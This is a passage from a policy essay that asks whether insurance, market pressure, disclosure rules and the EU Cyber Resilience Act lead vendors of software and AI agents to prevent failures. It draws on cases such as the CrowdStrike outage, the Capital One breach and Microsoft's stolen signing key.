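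Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new problem in insuring AI. The worry is realistic because most agents rely on a few families of models, but the example exaggerates it by assuming that a fault harms everyone. Whether an agent deletes a live database also depends on its access and its task, which differ between companies. Insurance Insider's sources expect AI losses to build up gradually across many policies rather than arrive in one disaster. Insurers would survive gradual losses more easily, although they would also be more likely to miss them.

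### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance went through a similar sequence of silent cover, exclusions and specialist products. The first policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had low limits. Cyber insurance became mainstream after a series of large breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers losses to learn from. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow in the same way and think that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right, but growth in AI insurance would not necessarily make the insured companies safer.

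The research on cyber insurers is mostly discouraging. A 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which Trout cites, found that insurers were using more data and technology to advertise, select clients and set prices, but the effect on what they did seemed minimal and largely symbolic.

Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, caused heavy losses from about 2019 to 2021. Insurers quickly adjusted their premiums, which Trout takes as a sign that they can price a risk once they know about it. But a higher premium improves security only if clients can lower it by taking more care. In a 2025 study that Allen summarises, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security. Insurers' requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced, and insurers had arguably helped to finance the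 criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

Trout is somewhat more positive, reporting that a few major insurers now invest in sophisticated models and loss prevention for their large cyber policies. Any improvement may therefore be concentrated among big clients. The findings in both accounts concern what insurers did, not how often their clients were breached, so they cannot show whether insurance made companies more secure.

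Allen also writes that insurers' requirements determined how companies handled cybersecurity in practice. This is hard to reconcile with the criticism unless the requirements changed what companies bought but did little to prevent breaches. The lawyers whom insurers appointed after a breach may have made matters worse, since they often discouraged written findings.

Agents' mistakes could be easier to insure than ransomware attacks in one respect, because paying for a database that an agent deleted does not encourage more deletions, whereas paying a ransom rewards the attacker. But insurers can't simply reuse their cyber questionnaires. A password check, for example, can establish who gave an agent its access, but not whether the agent should be deleting a table. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to AI insurers, examined 357 public AI incidents and told Hinton that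 standard cyber controls would not have helped in about 92% of them.

Kenneally's figure probably overstates the problem for business agents, because public incident databases include many incidents that don't involve them. In the database RAND examined, 84% of generative-AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. A tested backup is an old precaution that works just as well when an agent deletes the data as when a person does.

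Cyber insurers also failed to pool their incident data systematically, and Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard reports on AI incidents. Allen would add a voluntary database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names from reports and partly protects the people who file them from enforcement. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year. A similar system could give insurers much better data on routine agent failures.

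### The conditions for insurance to reduce harm

Trout's framework first considers whether firms have a reason to take too little care, since insurance can only improve on incentives that are already poor. It then considers whether insurers will make enough effort to outweigh moral hazard, which depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market. Trout applies it to catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI developers. Ordinary business agents do less well on most of the conditions:

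| Condition | When insurance is more likely to reduce harm | Business agents |
|---|---|---|
| Existing incentives | Firms ignore part of the harm or misjudge it | True of harm to outsiders and of poorly funded vendors, less so of a deployer's own data |
| Policyholder | Large commercial clients | True of large vendors and deployers, but not of small shops |
| Risk | Large losses, clear and strict liability, slow technological change, claims that appear quickly | Mostly smaller losses, unsettled law and fast-changing models; deletions appear quickly, but false records may not |
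| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual that its policyholders own | Specialists exist, but their limits are low |
| Market | Insurers keep enough of the benefit from research into prevention | A new market in which insurers may cut prices to win clients and collect data |

Inspecting a client costs money, so an insurer has less reason to do it for a small policy. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The specialists' limits of $25 million and $50 million are well below that. An insurer that collects a $2,000 premium from the shoe shop can't spend $5,000 studying the shop's refund agent, so it will probably send a questionnaire instead. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm or reduced it only slightly, while cover for catastrophic spills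 and leaks appears to have reduced it.

Insurers could avoid this cost by concentrating on vendors. One inspection of an agent that 10,000 shops use costs much less per shop, and a repair by the vendor protects all of them. Trout also expects insurers to be good at helping firms prove their products' quality, since an insurer that vouches for a bad product pays for the consequences. That could help a careful vendor whose buyers would otherwise compare only prices. But a vendor has little need for insurance if its contract caps what it owes at a year of fees, so the low caps in today's contracts weaken insurers' influence over vendors, where it would do the most good.

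Trout prefers an insurance mandate for catastrophic risks that encourages a few major AI developers to form a mutual. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a similar body that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. That research might make the underlying models more reliable for everyone, but insurance against catastrophes wouldn't give anyone a direct reason to prevent failures such as double refunds.

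### What insurers ask of agents

Some insurers have begun to examine the AI systems they cover. Allen reports that Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, and that Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. AIUC, which insures the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

Inspections like these can lead a vendor to improve its agent, but they can also just identify vendors that were already careful. The study of drivers separated the two effects by following the same people after they accepted monitoring. A comparable test of AIUC-1 would measure how often the same agents failed before and after their vendors adopted it, and record what the vendors changed. A list of certified companies, or a low rate of claims among them, would not show whether certification led vendors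 to improve their agents.

The requirements most likely to improve agents are those that stay useful when the model changes. A policy usually lasts a year, and a vendor may replace its agent's model several times before renewal, so an accuracy test from the first month may soon be out of date. A cap on refunds or a backup that the agent cannot delete will still limit the damage, and an insurer can cheaply check that it is in place.

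## What the software market did about poor quality

Long before anyone sold AI agents, software companies sold products with hidden flaws under contracts that capped their liability. Their record shows how a market responds to failures when buyers can't judge quality and vendors pay for little of the damage.

### Lemons, early winners and misplaced losses

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how bad products can drive out good ones if only the sellers can tell them apart. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), illustrates this with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell which is which will pay the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a $3,000 car at that price, so the good cars leave the market. Once buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price falls to $1,000.

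The market may not collapse like this when only a few products are bad. If 90% of the cars were good, buyers would pay up to $2,800, and any owner willing to accept $2,700 would still sell.

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used Akerlof's model to explain why weak security products survive even in fairly competitive markets. Managers may also have little desire to look closely at quality. Anderson notes that they often knowingly buy mediocre products from famous suppliers because that choice is unlikely to get them fired.

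Vendors would have a reason to neglect security even if buyers could see how secure a product was. Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers who have built their work around one product find it expensive to switch, so a company that gets ahead early may keep most of the market. Anderson sums up the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in many such markets. Strict security can also reduce a platform's sales, because it makes work harder for the developers who write programs for it. Agent vendors have similar reasons to hurry. A business can often replace the model behind an agent, but the connections and permissions it has set up around the agent are probably harder to replace.

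Anderson's other explanation is that the party able to protect a system often isn't the one that suffers when it fails. For example, if a customer in the United States disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was wrong or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

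Sometimes the victim is an outsider. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers from attack, but not even $1 to stop them from being used to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics* describes a proposal from 2000 to treat security weaknesses like air pollution, with credits companies could trade.

### Why companies ship first and fix later

Software companies also have a reason to rush, because sending a patch to a million customers costs little more than sending it to ten. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a company that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. In the model, a bigger market makes it more attractive to release a buggy product early and patch it later, because the cost of a patch is largely fixed.

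Suppose a program has a bug. Fixing it before launch costs $100,000 and delays sales by a month. Fixing it after launch costs $400,000, because the company also has to make sure the patch works on customers' computers. Launching early earns an extra $10 per customer, minus $2 for answering complaints about the bug. With 10,000 customers, the company would gain $80,000 from launching early but spend $300,000 more on the repair, so it fixes the bug first. With 100,000 customers, it would gain $800,000, so it ships the program with the bug. Expecting high sales doesn't give a carmaker the same reason to hurry, because it has to repair every recalled car separately.

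Shipping early can be good for customers too. If a customer pays $10 for a month's use worth $20 and loses $5 to the bug, the customer still comes out $5 ahead. Arora and colleagues find that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In the example, early release benefits society once there are about 23,000 customers, because society gains $13 from each. The company gains only $8 from each, so it waits unless it has at least 37,500 customers. A monopolist's high price also limits its number of customers, leaving fewer to share the fixed cost of a patch.

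The result is very different if the bug destroys data. Suppose it costs each of the 100,000 customers $50 before the patch arrives, and none of them knows about it in advance:

| Effect of launching a month early | Bug that wastes time ($5 each) | Bug that destroys data ($50 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Gains $500,000 | Gains $500,000 |
| Customers | Gain $500,000 | Lose $4,000,000 |
| Everyone together | Gain $1,000,000 | Lose $3,500,000 |

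Customers who knew about the destructive bug would refuse to buy until the company fixed it. The company profits from launching early only because customers can't see the bug, so hidden quality and cheap patching together are worse than either alone.

### What a patch can't repair

The model fits most agent errors well. In about nine in ten episodes from the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. A vendor that releases an agent early can learn from those errors and correct them. But a patch can't restore a database that an agent has already deleted, so it protects only the customers who still have theirs.

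A vendor can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes before launch without finding every bug. If the agent works on a copy of the data, or the infrastructure host keeps a backup that the agent can't delete, most deletions become a nuisance instead of a permanent loss. These safeguards make early release much more sensible, but they cost money and may not win the vendor any customers.

Conventional patches have also worked less well in practice than in the simplest model, because many customers don't install them. August, Dao and Kim cite 2014 data showing that fewer than 29% of Windows systems were up to date. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a critical flaw. Two months later the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

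Vendors of cloud software avoid this problem because they run the software themselves and can repair it for everyone. But in the theoretical model in *Patching the Cloud*, a cloud vendor releases its product earlier, with more defects, and repairs a smaller share of them than a vendor whose customers run the software. It does so even though it bears more of the cost of defects. Most agents depend on models in the cloud, so bearing more of that cost may not lead their vendors to release better products.

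Competition seems to make vendors launch and patch sooner. In the 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, which adds a rival, the company whose product offers customers more value launches earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but invests more in patches. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* found, in data on real vendors, that the threat of public disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days. Competition brought them forward by about 52 days, because users could punish the slower vendor. A 10% increase in a vendor's sales went with a patch about 2.5 days earlier, which fits the idea that the same repair is worth more in a larger market.

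These findings support the optimistic prediction, at least for known flaws. Customers can compare how quickly two vendors respond to the same published vulnerability, but they can't make that comparison for fabricated records nobody has found.

### How much investors punish failures

Shareholders might discipline a company even if its customers don't. Researchers measure this with event studies, which compare how a share price moves after an announcement with how they would have expected it to move given the rest of the market. If the market rises 1% and a share that normally moves with it falls 1%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −2%.

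*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) covers 147 announcements of vulnerabilities in the products of 18 software companies. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value, or $860 million. The loss was larger for severe flaws, for small vendors, in competitive markets and when the vendor had no patch ready. A vendor could therefore reduce its losses by preparing a patch before the announcement.

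Companies whose own systems are breached also lose market value. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found an average loss of 2.1% within two days across 66 breaches. But Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003), in *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*, examined 43 cases and found losses of more than 5% when attackers reached confidential data and no significant loss otherwise.

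The effect on share prices may not last. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) examined 79 breaches and found that share prices fell by about 0.6% on the day of the announcement. The loss grew the next day, then shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A company that doesn't need to raise money that week can ignore such a dip, although executives who are paid in shares may still mind.

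There is much less evidence on AI incidents. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04% at five American firms, ten times the 2.1% that Cavusoglu and colleagues found. Across the financial industry, it found a three-day loss of only 0.13%. With only five firms, one collapse could produce most of the 21.04% average, so the sample is too small to estimate what a failure would cost an agent vendor's shareholders.

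Share prices are an imperfect measure of pressure. They reflect what investors expect the company to lose rather than what its customers lost, and they exist only for listed companies, so a start-up can delete a customer's database without affecting any share price.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent test of whether a software vendor suffers commercially for a mistake came on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty configuration file for its security software, which runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Because there was no attacker, the case is closer to most agent failures than a data breach would be.

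CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the program crashed because the file made it look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20, so it read memory it should not have touched. An automated check should have rejected the file, but a bug in the check let it through. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. Automatic updates reach customers who never install patches themselves, but they can also spread a vendor's mistake before anyone can stop it.

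The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion in direct losses, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million.

CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% on the day of the outage and had lost more than a third of their value by early August, but by late November they were trading above their pre-outage price. The company reported that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the quarter that ended in October, down less than half a percentage point. It had offered customers extra products and more flexible terms to keep them, so the retention figure leaves out some of what the outage cost.

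High retention could mean that customers accepted CrowdStrike's repairs and apology, or that they found switching too expensive. Replacing security software on thousands of computers is a large and risky project, so the switching costs Anderson describes probably explain some of the retention. A customer could also reasonably judge that one terrible day didn't outweigh years of protection.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, at most 2% of Delta's stated losses. It also blamed Delta for recovering more slowly than other airlines. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue some of its claims, including one of gross negligence, which could get around the limit. The judge noted Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. Few customers could afford such a lawsuit.

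Even so, CrowdStrike made changes that should prevent similar failures. It added a check on the number of inputs and stopped the program from reading beyond them. It began releasing configuration files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and let customers decide when to accept them. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and its release process. The staged releases protect even customers who never change a setting, so they count as safety engineering even by a demanding standard.

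The timing is less encouraging. Staged releases were a well-known practice, and CrowdStrike already let customers delay updates to the program itself. It extended similar protection to configuration files only after an accident that cost other companies billions of dollars. In terms of the L/k model, the firm had either underestimated the loss or ignored the part that fell on others, and we cannot tell which from the outage.

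### Microsoft's change of direction

Microsoft is the main example of a vendor that went much further. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through its web server software. Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, told businesses hit by both worms to look at alternatives immediately. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees, in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted.

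Microsoft then stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months. It trained some 8,500 people in secure programming and had them search the existing code for flaws. In 2004 it made a method called the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products. Under this method, developers have to:

1. list the ways an attacker could misuse a design before they write the code;
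2. avoid programming functions that are known to be dangerous;
3. run tools that search the code for common errors;
4. pass a final security review, which can delay the release.

Microsoft also changed its defaults. Windows Server 2003 did not install the web server unless the customer asked for it, and an update to Windows XP in 2004 turned the firewall on for everyone.

By Microsoft's count, researchers disclosed 119 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year and 66 in its successor, Windows Vista, in its first year, a drop of 45%. Microsoft also counted 34 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first three years of its database SQL Server 2000 and three in the first three years of SQL Server 2005, a drop of 91%. The number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look, and Vista sold poorly, which may have made it a less attractive target. But people had much less reason to ignore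 SQL Server, and a 91% drop is hard to explain by a lack of interest alone.

Microsoft's change came only weeks after Anderson presented the paper, and it fits his theory surprisingly well. A company racing for market share has good reason to ship early. By 2002 Microsoft had already won most of its markets, so it had less to gain from speed and more to lose if large customers left. The worms were also visible, and it was widely known that they had exploited Microsoft's software. Agent vendors are still racing, and many of their failures are harder to see. On this reading, the market could eventually push them to make a similar effort, but perhaps only after a few have secured their position.

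Microsoft dissolved Trustworthy Computing as a separate group in 2014. Later breaches of its cloud services prompted the company to promise again to put security first.

### What disclosure laws achieved

Governments can make failures visible without waiting for a worm to expose them. California's 2003 law was the first in the United States to require companies to tell people when an unauthorized person had obtained their personal data, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. Companies that had kept breaches quiet now had to pay for notification letters and deal with angry customers and reporters, while people who received a letter could watch their bank accounts for fraud.

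Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after they adopted disclosure laws. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by a modest 6.1% on average. That figure includes the effects of both better security and quicker action by victims, so the part due to companies' precautions could be smaller.

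Most agent failures would not trigger these laws. A company has to notify people if its agent exposes certain personal data to the wrong person, but generally not if the agent deletes sales records or refuses valid refunds.

Listed companies also have to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. This disclosure can help people who own no shares. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a general warning is much weaker than a safety record. The paper also cites research on cybersecurity, which found that the risks companies disclosed predicted later breaches until 2011, when official guidance led companies to list such risks whether or not they were especially exposed.

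AI disclosures already look more like the warnings. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that built or used the systems, and checked whether the filings named the relevant type of risk. Companies had disclosed that type, either before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, which include errors and attacks, and for 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led to a filing change that mentioned the incident.

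The 67% for ordinary agent failures offers limited reassurance because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. A buyer who reads that a company's AI "may produce errors" doesn't learn how often its agent deletes files. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI system safety, the relevant passages named only the company as a victim, through lawsuits, fines or lost revenue. We would expect this from firms that respond to the losses they bear.

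Since 2023, American listed companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it important to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this approach to serious AI incidents, including systematic model failures and major outages. The Securities and Exchange Commission has so far declined to write special rules for AI. Even if it wrote them, the deletion of one small customer's database would rarely matter to investors in a large vendor.

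### Why the EU made security compulsory

The European Union concluded that disclosure and market pressure weren't enough. When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it gave reasons close to Akerlof's and Anderson's: many digital products had widespread vulnerabilities and received too few updates, and buyers lacked the information to choose secure ones. Anderson's later *Security Economics* notes that the EU had already adopted policies based on security economists' studies of cybercrime and infrastructure.

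The Commission considered voluntary measures but chose binding rules for nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It estimated that complying would cost companies about €29 billion and that the rules would reduce losses from incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. These are forecasts by the law's sponsor, and nobody can check them yet.

The Act took effect in December 2024. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the Act's requirements, however, apply only from December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is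 higher.

These rules directly limit shipping first and fixing later, because a company can no longer legally sell a product with an exploitable flaw it knows about, and it must pay for repairs it might otherwise have skipped. But they do much less about agents that fail without an attacker. The Act concerns cybersecurity, so it may require a coding tool installed on a developer's computer to resist intruders but not to ask before deleting a database. Agents that run entirely as cloud services mostly fall outside the Act, unless they support a product it covers.

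## How cloud security improved after breaches

Cloud computing is probably the closest precedent for agents. A cloud provider rents out computers and storage over the internet, each customer configures them, and one wrong setting can expose or destroy a lot of data. Providers eventually built protections that apply by default, but some took a decade, and customers bore most of the losses in the meantime.

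### The shared responsibility model

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, divides security work with its customers. According to its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, and customers look after what they put there. The split depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine through EC2 has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. AWS does more of the work for its storage service, S3, but the customer still decides who can open the files.

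The division is reasonable up to a point, because AWS can't know whether a folder of photographs belongs to a news site that wants them public or a clinic that wants them private. But the party the model makes responsible may not be the one that could prevent the most failures for the least money. If 10,000 customers misunderstand the same setting, each mistake counts as a customer error, even if the provider could have prevented them all by changing the setting once. In 2019 the research firm Gartner predicted that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. That forecast reflects how the industry assigns responsibility as much as what causes breaches.

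### Public storage buckets

S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private by default, but customers could open them to the internet in several ways, and many did so by mistake. In June 2017, for example, a security researcher found personal details of 198 million American voters in a bucket that a political data firm had left open. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that breaches through public cloud storage go back more than 15 years.

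In 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any other setting that would make a bucket public. It was on by default only for buckets that customers created by hand on AWS's website. Companies with many buckets usually create them with software instead, so the default did not protect some of the customers that a breach would harm most.

In December 2022, AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that the block would apply to all new buckets, however customers created them. The change began on 5 April 2023 and had reached every AWS region by 28 April, according to AWS (2023). AWS had long recommended the setting as good practice, so uncertainty about which setting was safer doesn't explain the four-year delay.

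The best public data on the results come from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security products and studies its own customers' accounts. Its *State of AWS Security* (2022) found that 2% of S3 buckets were public in September 2022, and that 36% of the organisations using S3 had at least one public bucket. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) put the share of public buckets at 1.5% in 2023 and 1.48% in 2024, even though the share of buckets covered by the block rose from 73% to 79% between those years.

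Datadog concludes that safe defaults are extremely powerful, but its S3 figures support this only weakly. The small drop after 2022 could come from a change in the sample, which grew from about 600 organisations to thousands. Companies also make some buckets public on purpose, to publish images and other parts of websites. The evidence from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, is somewhat better. Azure began to block public access by default on storage accounts created after November 2023, and the share of public containers fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year.

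Progress was slow partly because AWS didn't change existing buckets. Suppose a company has 1,000 old buckets, 15 of them public by mistake, and creates 200 new ones that are all private. The public share falls from 1.5% to 1.25%, but the same 15 buckets are still exposed. By 2025 adoption of the block was levelling off, and Tafani-Dereeper reports that public storage was still leaking medical records, database backups and financial records.

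### How the Capital One intruder got in

In July 2019 the bank Capital One announced that an intruder had stolen the details of about 98 million Americans who had applied for its credit cards. The bank stored the data with AWS and used a firewall there to filter out malicious web traffic. Any machine rented from AWS can ask an internal "metadata service" for temporary credentials, which work like a password for other AWS services. Outsiders can't reach the metadata service directly. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) describes how the intruder got around this:

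1. The intruder sent the firewall a request that was really meant for the metadata service.
2. The bank had misconfigured the firewall, so it passed the request on.
3. The metadata service treated the request as coming from the bank's own machine and returned credentials, which the firewall relayed to the intruder.
4. The credentials allowed the intruder to list and read the files in the bank's storage buckets, which was far more access than a firewall needed.

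Security specialists call this trick server-side request forgery. Amazon told Krebs on Security that the misconfigured firewall, not AWS's own infrastructure, had caused the intrusion. It also listed services that customers could use to reduce such risks, most of them separate from the basic product. Evan Johnson, who managed product security at the internet company Cloudflare, put more of the responsibility on AWS. He argued that it could require extra identifying information in each request to the metadata service, as Google already did, but admitted that this might break a lot of older software.

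In October 2019 the senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon over the Capital One breach. They wrote that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections against this kind of attack and AWS did not, according to the news site CIO Dive's summary of their letter. Experts had discussed the weakness publicly for five years, and American Banker's *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach* describes an August 2018 email that appeared to alert Amazon to it. AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had already defended the company in an August 2019 letter quoted in BloombergQuint's *Senators Ask FTC to Probe Amazon Actions in Capital One Breach*. He blamed the bank's firewall and wrote that AWS gave customers clear guidance on protecting themselves.

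Both Capital One and Amazon could reasonably be blamed for the breach. Capital One misconfigured its firewall and gave it too much access. But every AWS customer had the same metadata service, and only Amazon could change it.

### Who paid, and what Amazon changed

Capital One paid the penalties. In August 2020 the OCC (2020), the federal agency that supervises national banks, fined it $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessments before moving important systems to the cloud and failing to correct the problems promptly. Customers also filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action, and both companies denied all liability (American Banker, *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million*). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final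 Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) mentions commitments by Capital One to change its security practices, but none by Amazon.

The fine and the settlement add up to $270 million, or about $2.75 for each of the 98 million people. The bank had other costs too, including its own investigation. But penalizing the bank was a limited way to make clouds safer, because the bank could fix only its own part of the cloud.

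Amazon still acted fairly quickly, launching a second version of the metadata service in November 2019, four months after Capital One announced the breach. To get credentials from this version, a program has to request a temporary token, using a type of request that a tricked server usually can't send, and then present the token. This blocks most attacks of the kind used on Capital One.

The new version was optional, however, and each machine kept accepting the old kind of request unless the customer turned it off. Datadog measured how many machines required the new version:

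| Year | Share of EC2 machines that required the new version |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | About half |

The 2023 figure comes from Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement*, and the 2025 figure comes from Tafani-Dereeper. Datadog's November 2026 edition has no newer figure.

Almost three years after IMDSv2 launched, 93% of machines still accepted the old requests. Datadog blamed the lack of a safe default, and later events largely support this. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), a new version of Amazon's operating system required IMDSv2 from March 2023, the quickest way to launch a machine on AWS's website did so from November, and newly released machine types were due to follow in mid-2024. In March 2024, AWS also let customers make IMDSv2 the default for all new machines in an account (AWS,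 2024). By September 2024, 42% of machines less than two weeks old required it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

Greater awareness may explain part of the rise, but the effort of switching doesn't explain why so many customers waited. In 2024, 70% of machines had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, so their owners could have turned off the old one without breaking anything, yet only 32% of machines required the new version. Customers were therefore leaving a free protection switched off on at least 38% of machines. The economic models of prevention assume that a firm compares the costs and benefits of each precaution, but many of these firms had probably never made the comparison.

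Nobody has published counts of the breaches that used this trick before and after the change, so the evidence shows only that fewer machines are exposed to it. The new version also doesn't stop malicious software already running on a machine, which can request a token itself. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes a family of malware, Shai-Hulud, that gets in through a corrupted software component and then collects credentials from the metadata service.

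### Stolen passwords at Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyses business data for other companies. In the spring of 2024 criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords and took data from companies that included Ticketmaster and AT&T. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, identified about 165 organisations that might have been affected. Malware on employees' and contractors' computers had collected the passwords, some as early as 2020, and nobody had changed them since.

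Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have stopped most of these logins. Snowflake offered it but left individual users to sign up for it. The company said it had found no evidence that a flaw or breach in its own platform was to blame. As in Capital One's case, the customers had not done their share of the security work, but the provider had made it very easy for them to neglect it.

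Snowflake moved much faster than Amazon had. In July 2024 it let administrators require multi-factor login for everyone in their company. From October it required multi-factor login by default for people using new accounts, and in December it announced a plan to block password-only logins by November 2025.

Snowflake's multi-factor authentication requirement covers only people, since a program can't type in a code from a phone. Programs, including agents, use keys or tokens instead, so a thief who steals an agent's key isn't asked for a second proof of identity. A stolen password alone should now be much less useful, but there is no public count of break-ins at Snowflake's customers from before and after the change.

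Customers of the breached companies again sued those companies, which had used Snowflake's service, and also sued Snowflake itself. The *Order Granting Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana records that a judicial panel brought the Snowflake cases together in that court in October 2024. The retailer Neiman Marcus agreed on the main terms of a settlement four months later.

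### Microsoft's stolen key

Providers can also fail at their own share of the work. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had a key that Microsoft used to sign digital passes proving that a user had logged in. The key let the group forge passes, and a separate flaw made them work for almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, whatever settings the customer chose.

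The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The intruders used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021, but Microsoft put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but it also worked for business and government accounts. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

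The Board also criticised how Microsoft explained the breach. In September 2023 the company published a probable root cause. In November it told the Board that this account was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. If only the provider has the full records, customers have to trust its explanation, as they often do after an agent fails.

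The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. A customer on a cheaper plan would have had little chance of noticing that someone was reading its mail through a weakness in Microsoft's system. The alert had raised false alarms before, so it exposed the intrusion only because someone investigated this time.

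In July 2023, after talks with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Microsoft promised to give customers on standard plans access to logs it had reserved for premium plans. Federal agencies received them in February 2024, and Microsoft doubled the default storage period to 180 days. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended that all providers include such logs at no extra charge.

The Board also wanted Microsoft's leaders to consider holding back new features until security had improved, much as Microsoft had done with Windows in 2002. In May 2024 the company told employees to put security above everything else and tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals. It later moved its signing keys into better protected systems. These changes are substantial, but thefts of such a key are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence that the changes worked.

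The government had unusual power over Microsoft because it was a major customer and a victim, and its review board could question the company in detail. The board no longer does this work because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Why some safe defaults took so long

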